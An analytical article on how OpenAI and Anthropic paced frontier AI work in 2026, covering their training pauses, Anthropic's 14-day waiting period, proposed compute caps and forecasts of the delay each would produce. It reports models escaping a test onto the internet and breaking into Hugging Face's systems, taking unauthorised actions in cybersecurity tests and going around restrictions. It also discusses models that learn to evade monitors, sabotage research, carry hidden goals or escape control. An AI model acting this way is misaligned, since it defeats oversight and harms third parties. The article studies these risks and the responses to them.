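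The November filing gives both of them some support. The threshold that Anthropic told investors it had met is close to the old AI R&D-5, which would have required protection against states. Anthropic based the determination on a forecast, before any model had crossed the threshold, and it is hard to imagine the company doing so if the result had been a pause of several years. This fits Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would become easier, although securities law also gave the company a reason to disclose. But although the determination might once have stopped the company's training, Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the public cannot see the forecasts behind it.

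In April, Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to keep releasing models almost regardless of which safeguards were ready. He promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if the company ever took an extended pause that seriously hurt it. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models, a step its policy had not explicitly required.

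## Delays and waiting periods adopted in 2026

Before Anthropic's step at the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed some training, testing or releases since August, usually for a few weeks. A written capability threshold for hacking contributed to one of these delays, but none happened because a company had declared that a model had crossed a threshold for AI research. In November Anthropic also announced an experiment with a waiting period, a fixed time during which its staff may not use a new model to improve later ones.

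### The training pauses of August

During an internal test in July, OpenAI's models escaped onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The models had picked the company as a possible source of material for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, which was not involved in the break-in.

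On 18 August, OpenAI gave both developments as reasons for slowing down. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company first wanted to train at a smaller scale, check that its safeguards worked, and collect "more evidence of alignment".

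The smaller pause could end once engineers had finished a list of tasks. The condition for the largest run was harder to meet, because someone had to decide how much evidence of alignment was enough. OpenAI included a similar condition in its September proposal that every frontier run should have safety documentation before it continues.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to slow Astra's development in August until it had the right safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company acted before it had designated Astra as Critical, which was more cautious than the text of the policy required, and it also paused training on other models.

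That is some evidence that OpenAI would also slow down as it approached its Critical threshold for AI research, whose stop clause has almost the same wording. It is weaker evidence about how long OpenAI would wait, because the safeguards for Astra took weeks to build and those for a fully automated researcher might take years.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its own work during the same weeks, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Anthropic had earlier argued that it did not immediately need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

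The more disruptive part of this pause affected reinforcement learning, which takes place in many separate practice environments. Anthropic stopped using the higher-risk ones for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor the models there. Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it can train the model to evade the monitor, so the company adapted the classifier to avoid this. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Some environments could not be used again until a person had reviewed them, and others until the company had improved the classifier.

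The pause applied to each environment separately, and work could restart in an environment once the safeguard was ready there. Anthropic used a similar rule for its staff when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could go back.

Both pauses were partial. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, at about this time, though the forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that the company had finished training it some time before. The post describes the pauses as far narrower and shorter than what campaigners for a pause want, but still substantial, because each company stopped the parts of its work that it could not trust and waited until precautions were in place.

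The companies also acted only after their models had broken into real systems. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the changes a good first step. But serious preventative controls still seemed to him to be missing, and he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". If-then commitments are meant to provide that predictability.

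### OpenAI's halt and its shelved model

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access during training. No written threshold required the September halt. It was broader than the August pause, which had covered only reinforcement learning.

OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This set a condition for resuming, but OpenAI's managers decided which safeguards to add and when they were confident. By November, when OpenAI described its new arrangements, frontier training ran without live internet access and its strongest models continually tested the containment. These measures improved on what the company had in September and addressed the kind of failure that had just happened,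 but they would do less to show that a model doing AI research was not sabotaging that research.

On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. A more persistent model is more likely to go around a restriction that blocks its task. Beaumont gives no date or list of requirements for the release. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

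The timing suggests that the decision had some downside for OpenAI, because its annual developer conference, where Altman was due to give the main speech, began the next day. But AI executives were also due to meet President Trump that day, so the company had something to gain from looking careful.

### Anthropic's delay before training its next model

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the whole passage. Anthropic had decided to hold the next generation to "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had reached by then, and it wanted the extra time mainly to improve the security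 of the weights and the model's alignment.

The delay was a management decision. No incident had prompted it, and Amodei did not attribute it to a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Yet it resembled a conditional pause, and the stop clause that Anthropic had removed in February, because the company judged that its safeguards were not good enough for the next model, delayed training it, and planned to start once they were. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic might extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

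Outsiders could check more under the old clause because it named a published security standard. Amodei's passage about the delay does not define the higher standard, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell in January whether the company has met it or has decided that six weeks was long enough. The new decision is stricter on alignment, which the old clause did not make a condition for training. In the formula for a conditional pause, Anthropic's management has chosen t and can revise s without breaking a published rule.

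To support the decision, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

Some readers doubted that the delay meant much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have used the time and chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. That is a fair point about an outright lie, but if the delay was real and just came at a convenient time, there would be nothing to expose.

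Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic's main rival had also slowed down that autumn, so the decision was not purely a case of one company stopping while everyone else continued.

Karnofsky had expected a company that paused alone to look too alarmist and lose investors to its rivals. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence, because it covers one morning's trading and rumours of a breakthrough at Anthropic in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, but it suggests that investors thought the company could afford a six-week delay. The delay therefore fell short of the extended and seriously harmful pause that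 Mowshowitz had said would prove him wrong about Anthropic.

The table compares the delays.

| Delay | Reason given | What stopped | Length | Condition for restarting | Written threshold involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in, and possible Critical hacking ability in Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger research environments and monitoring; for the largest run, tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Hacking, for Astra |
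| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments | New monitoring, or a review by a person | None cited |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An incident during training | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Eleven days | Confidence in additional safeguards | None |
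| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unauthorised behaviour | Release | No date given | Meeting OpenAI's own standard for release | None |
| Anthropic, November to January | A higher standard for the next generation | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment | None cited |

### Waiting a fixed time whatever the safeguards

Each of these delays ends when the company is satisfied that some condition has been met. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought pacing should work this way. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay.

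In the same November essay, Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. He called this an experiment and a first small step. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the promise in full.

A conditional pause lasts max(0, s − t), which can be zero, while a waiting period of w days always lasts w days. The developer cannot shorten the waiting period by finishing the safeguards early, choosing an easier standard or accepting a weak argument about misalignment. Its drawback is that it ends on schedule even if the safeguards are unfinished or tests have shown that the model is dangerous. A developer bound by both rules would wait for the longer of the two, max(w, s − t).

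Anthropic's promise restricts only the use of the new model for research "aimed at" better capabilities. During the 14 days, its researchers can keep improving capabilities with older models, and they can use the new one for safety research or to write code for customers. Work that serves both safety and capabilities is harder to classify, because a project with another aim might be exempt even if it helped improve the next model.

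The period also starts when training ends, so the promise, read literally, does not prevent staff from using an unfinished version of the model for research before then. The promise also changes nothing if Anthropic would have spent two weeks testing a new model before letting researchers use it anyway. An outside evaluator with access to the company's internal records could check both points.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer waiting period, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. During that time, nobody could use a model with significantly greater capabilities to enhance future frontier models. He treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from mundane uses of AI, such as writing code to filter training data, to models that build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks companies should not do the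 latter, and proposed the waiting period to draw a line between the two.

Somebody would have to decide which models are significantly more capable, so defining a threshold would again be difficult. This should be less of a problem here, because a developer that admits its model is a big advance would have to delay only one use of it, by two or three months, and would know this beforehand.

Waiting also gives people time to examine a model before it can influence its successor. A model with a hidden harmful goal could do the most damage by corrupting the training of the next one. Two weeks is enough for some tests, but only the longer legal period would leave time for an 11-week investigation like METR's at Anthropic.

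### How much time these measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it, has estimated how long each measure would delay particular advances. Most of the figures come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), and the figure for a cap on computing power comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

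| Measure | Main assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | It begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement in a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period | The developer keeps to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress | About 2 weeks and about 4 weeks to the same two points |
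| Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | It begins in January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

Lifland defines full automation as AI that matches the best human AI researchers. The estimates for the waiting periods and the pretraining delay are medians from the Project's model of AI progress. Lifland warned that the estimates for the 60- to 90-day rule are highly uncertain and come from wide ranges of possible results. Lifland also called the assumption about incremental improvements generous, since Amodei's rule would apply only to significantly more capable models. The estimate for the cap is rougher still and measures the delay to a different event, so the table does not show that a cap is exactly six times as effective as a 60- to 90-day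 wait.

Research continues with the previous model during a waiting period, so a wait of 75 days, halfway between 60 and 90, delays progress by less than 75 days each time. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the old model lets a company do research twice as fast as it could without AI, and the new one 2.5 times as fast. In a 14-day wait, the company does 28 days' worth of unaided research instead of 35. It can make up the missing seven days' worth in 2.8 days once the new model is available. After a 75-day wait, making up the shortfall takes 15 days.

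If each model were a quarter faster than the last, a company would lose about 17 days over six generations under the 14-day rule and about three months under the 75-day rule. With a larger jump between models, each wait would lose the company more time, because it would have to do without a bigger improvement.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calculated that if AI escaped human control after six more generations of Claude, a 14-day wait for each generation would delay the escape by at most 84 days. He assumed that no progress happens during the waits, which he considered generous. He compared Anthropic to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he had pictured Amodei slowing to 50, but after the new essay he revised the figure to 85.

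The Project estimated that the pretraining delay would do less to postpone dangerous capabilities than any other part of the November announcement, even though it set Anthropic back the most against its rivals. Amodei was thinking of those rivals when he called six weeks very substantial, since a company that starts later can lose much of its lead. The delay has less effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive because Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks improving the methods that the delayed run will use. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this effect.

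A better argument for the delay as a safety measure is that Anthropic could use the time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. The benefit would then come from those safeguards rather than the few days of slower progress. The Project's figures don't include this benefit because they measure only time.

Lifland was more positive about the 14-day rule than Häggström was. He called a two-week delay to full automation "non-negligible" and said the rule would give Anthropic practice at a technique that it or the government could later apply for longer. He still wanted a period longer than 60 to 90 days.

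The Project had proposed a waiting period earlier, in August, when *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that companies might use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months before. That is about three times as long as Amodei's upper figure. It would also postpone the point at which AI systems become able to sabotage research or train their successors to share their own goals.

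### Limits on computing power

A cap on computing power slows research by limiting a resource it needs. Developers divide their chips among uses such as serving customers, training new models and running experiments. Larsen and Dean would limit the share that goes to capabilities research, which they define to include experimenting with better methods, producing training data, training more capable models, and using AI internally for any of these.

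The example company uses 64% of its computing power for such research and 19% to serve customers. Capping the research share at 15% would cut that research's computing power by more than three-quarters. The company could keep all its chips running by using the freed computing power for customers and safety research. A cap is therefore cheaper than an outright pause, and might even increase revenue in the short run.

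The main difficulty is knowing what the chips are used for. Under the proposal, a company would log every job with details such as the user, the model and the time it took on each chip. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

Many jobs are hard to classify. The proposal counts any job that improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This closes a gap in Anthropic's wording, which refers to what research is aimed at. The proposal also tracks customers' conversations that the company later uses for training. Larsen and Dean admitted that they could not give a precise definition and were not very confident in any particular detail. They thought the exact definition mattered little as long as it did not allow any large benefit to capabilities.

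Lifland and colleagues had suggested another way to avoid arguments about classification. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers, for example, and at least 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for everything else. They would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that used that share to advance capabilities would be giving its discoveries to its rivals.

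A cap, like a waiting period, does not depend on anyone accepting an argument that a model is safe, which is why Westover preferred such limits to safety cases. It also keeps working if nobody notices that a model has crossed a threshold. But no developer has adopted one. The Project thought a cap might gain a year, but that this was most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking control, so governments would have to use that year to put a more lasting policy in place.

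Verified records of computing power would also be useful for conditional pauses. They could show whether the chips Anthropic had reserved for pretraining stood idle, ran safety research or moved straight to other capabilities work. The sceptical commenter wanted to know this, and a rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know it too.

### Whether to slow down or stop

Amodei argued against a general pause because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. In his view, the size of the risks depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, Amodei wrote of the risks, "we can make them very small". He wants enough time to make those choices. He had argued in September that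 developers must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

The AI Futures Project thinks this would take far longer than Amodei allows. It expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align an AI system much more capable than people. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland therefore argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

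If China refused and seemed determined to race, the Project would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. It therefore shares Amodei's first concern, but the two disagree about whether a pause would make an agreement more likely and how much time safety work needs. An American pause might also slow China directly. Lifland and colleagues pointed out that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so a pause would leave them less to copy.

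Their preferred laws differ for the same reasons. Amodei would let the government block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. A company could not waive this conditional pause. The Project accepts that governments should have this power, but it trusts caps more because blocking models would require officials to make contested judgements about each one.

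Häggström went further than the Project, saying he thought Anthropic should stop without waiting for anyone. He noted that Amodei favours a delay of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry but has adopted only 14 days for his own company. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Amodei's position as a reasonable bet. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most advanced AI and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone doubles the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%, because somebody else builds it. This argument holds only if stopping would not change what the others do, and Häggström and the Project both hope that it would. The argument also assumes that Anthropic really is that much safer, which is the assumption Anthropic's leaders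 are least able to judge impartially.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) questioned that assumption. Mowshowitz thought Amodei had asserted without argument that good management and moderate caution could make the risk acceptable. He granted that this is largely true of today's systems, where safeguards mostly solve the problems, and that careless developers can make things worse. He considered it an open question whether the same approach would work for much more capable AI.

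Mowshowitz also criticised Amodei's main reason for staying at the frontier, the "Race to the Top". Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread, so he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He says those companies often copy it after hearing this a few times. Mowshowitz liked the method. But Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's own safety standards were still woefully inadequate, so spreading them did not justify the acceleration. Amodei also concedes that a company can set an example without being in first place. This weakens the case against a longer wait, since falling a few months behind would not end Anthropic's influence.

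Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that the United States had other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei said the American lead was rarely more than six to twelve months. A two-month delay from a longer waiting period would be shorter than that lead, but a year's delay from a cap on computing power could use up all of it. The many years that the Project thinks safety requires would exceed the lead unless China slowed down as well.
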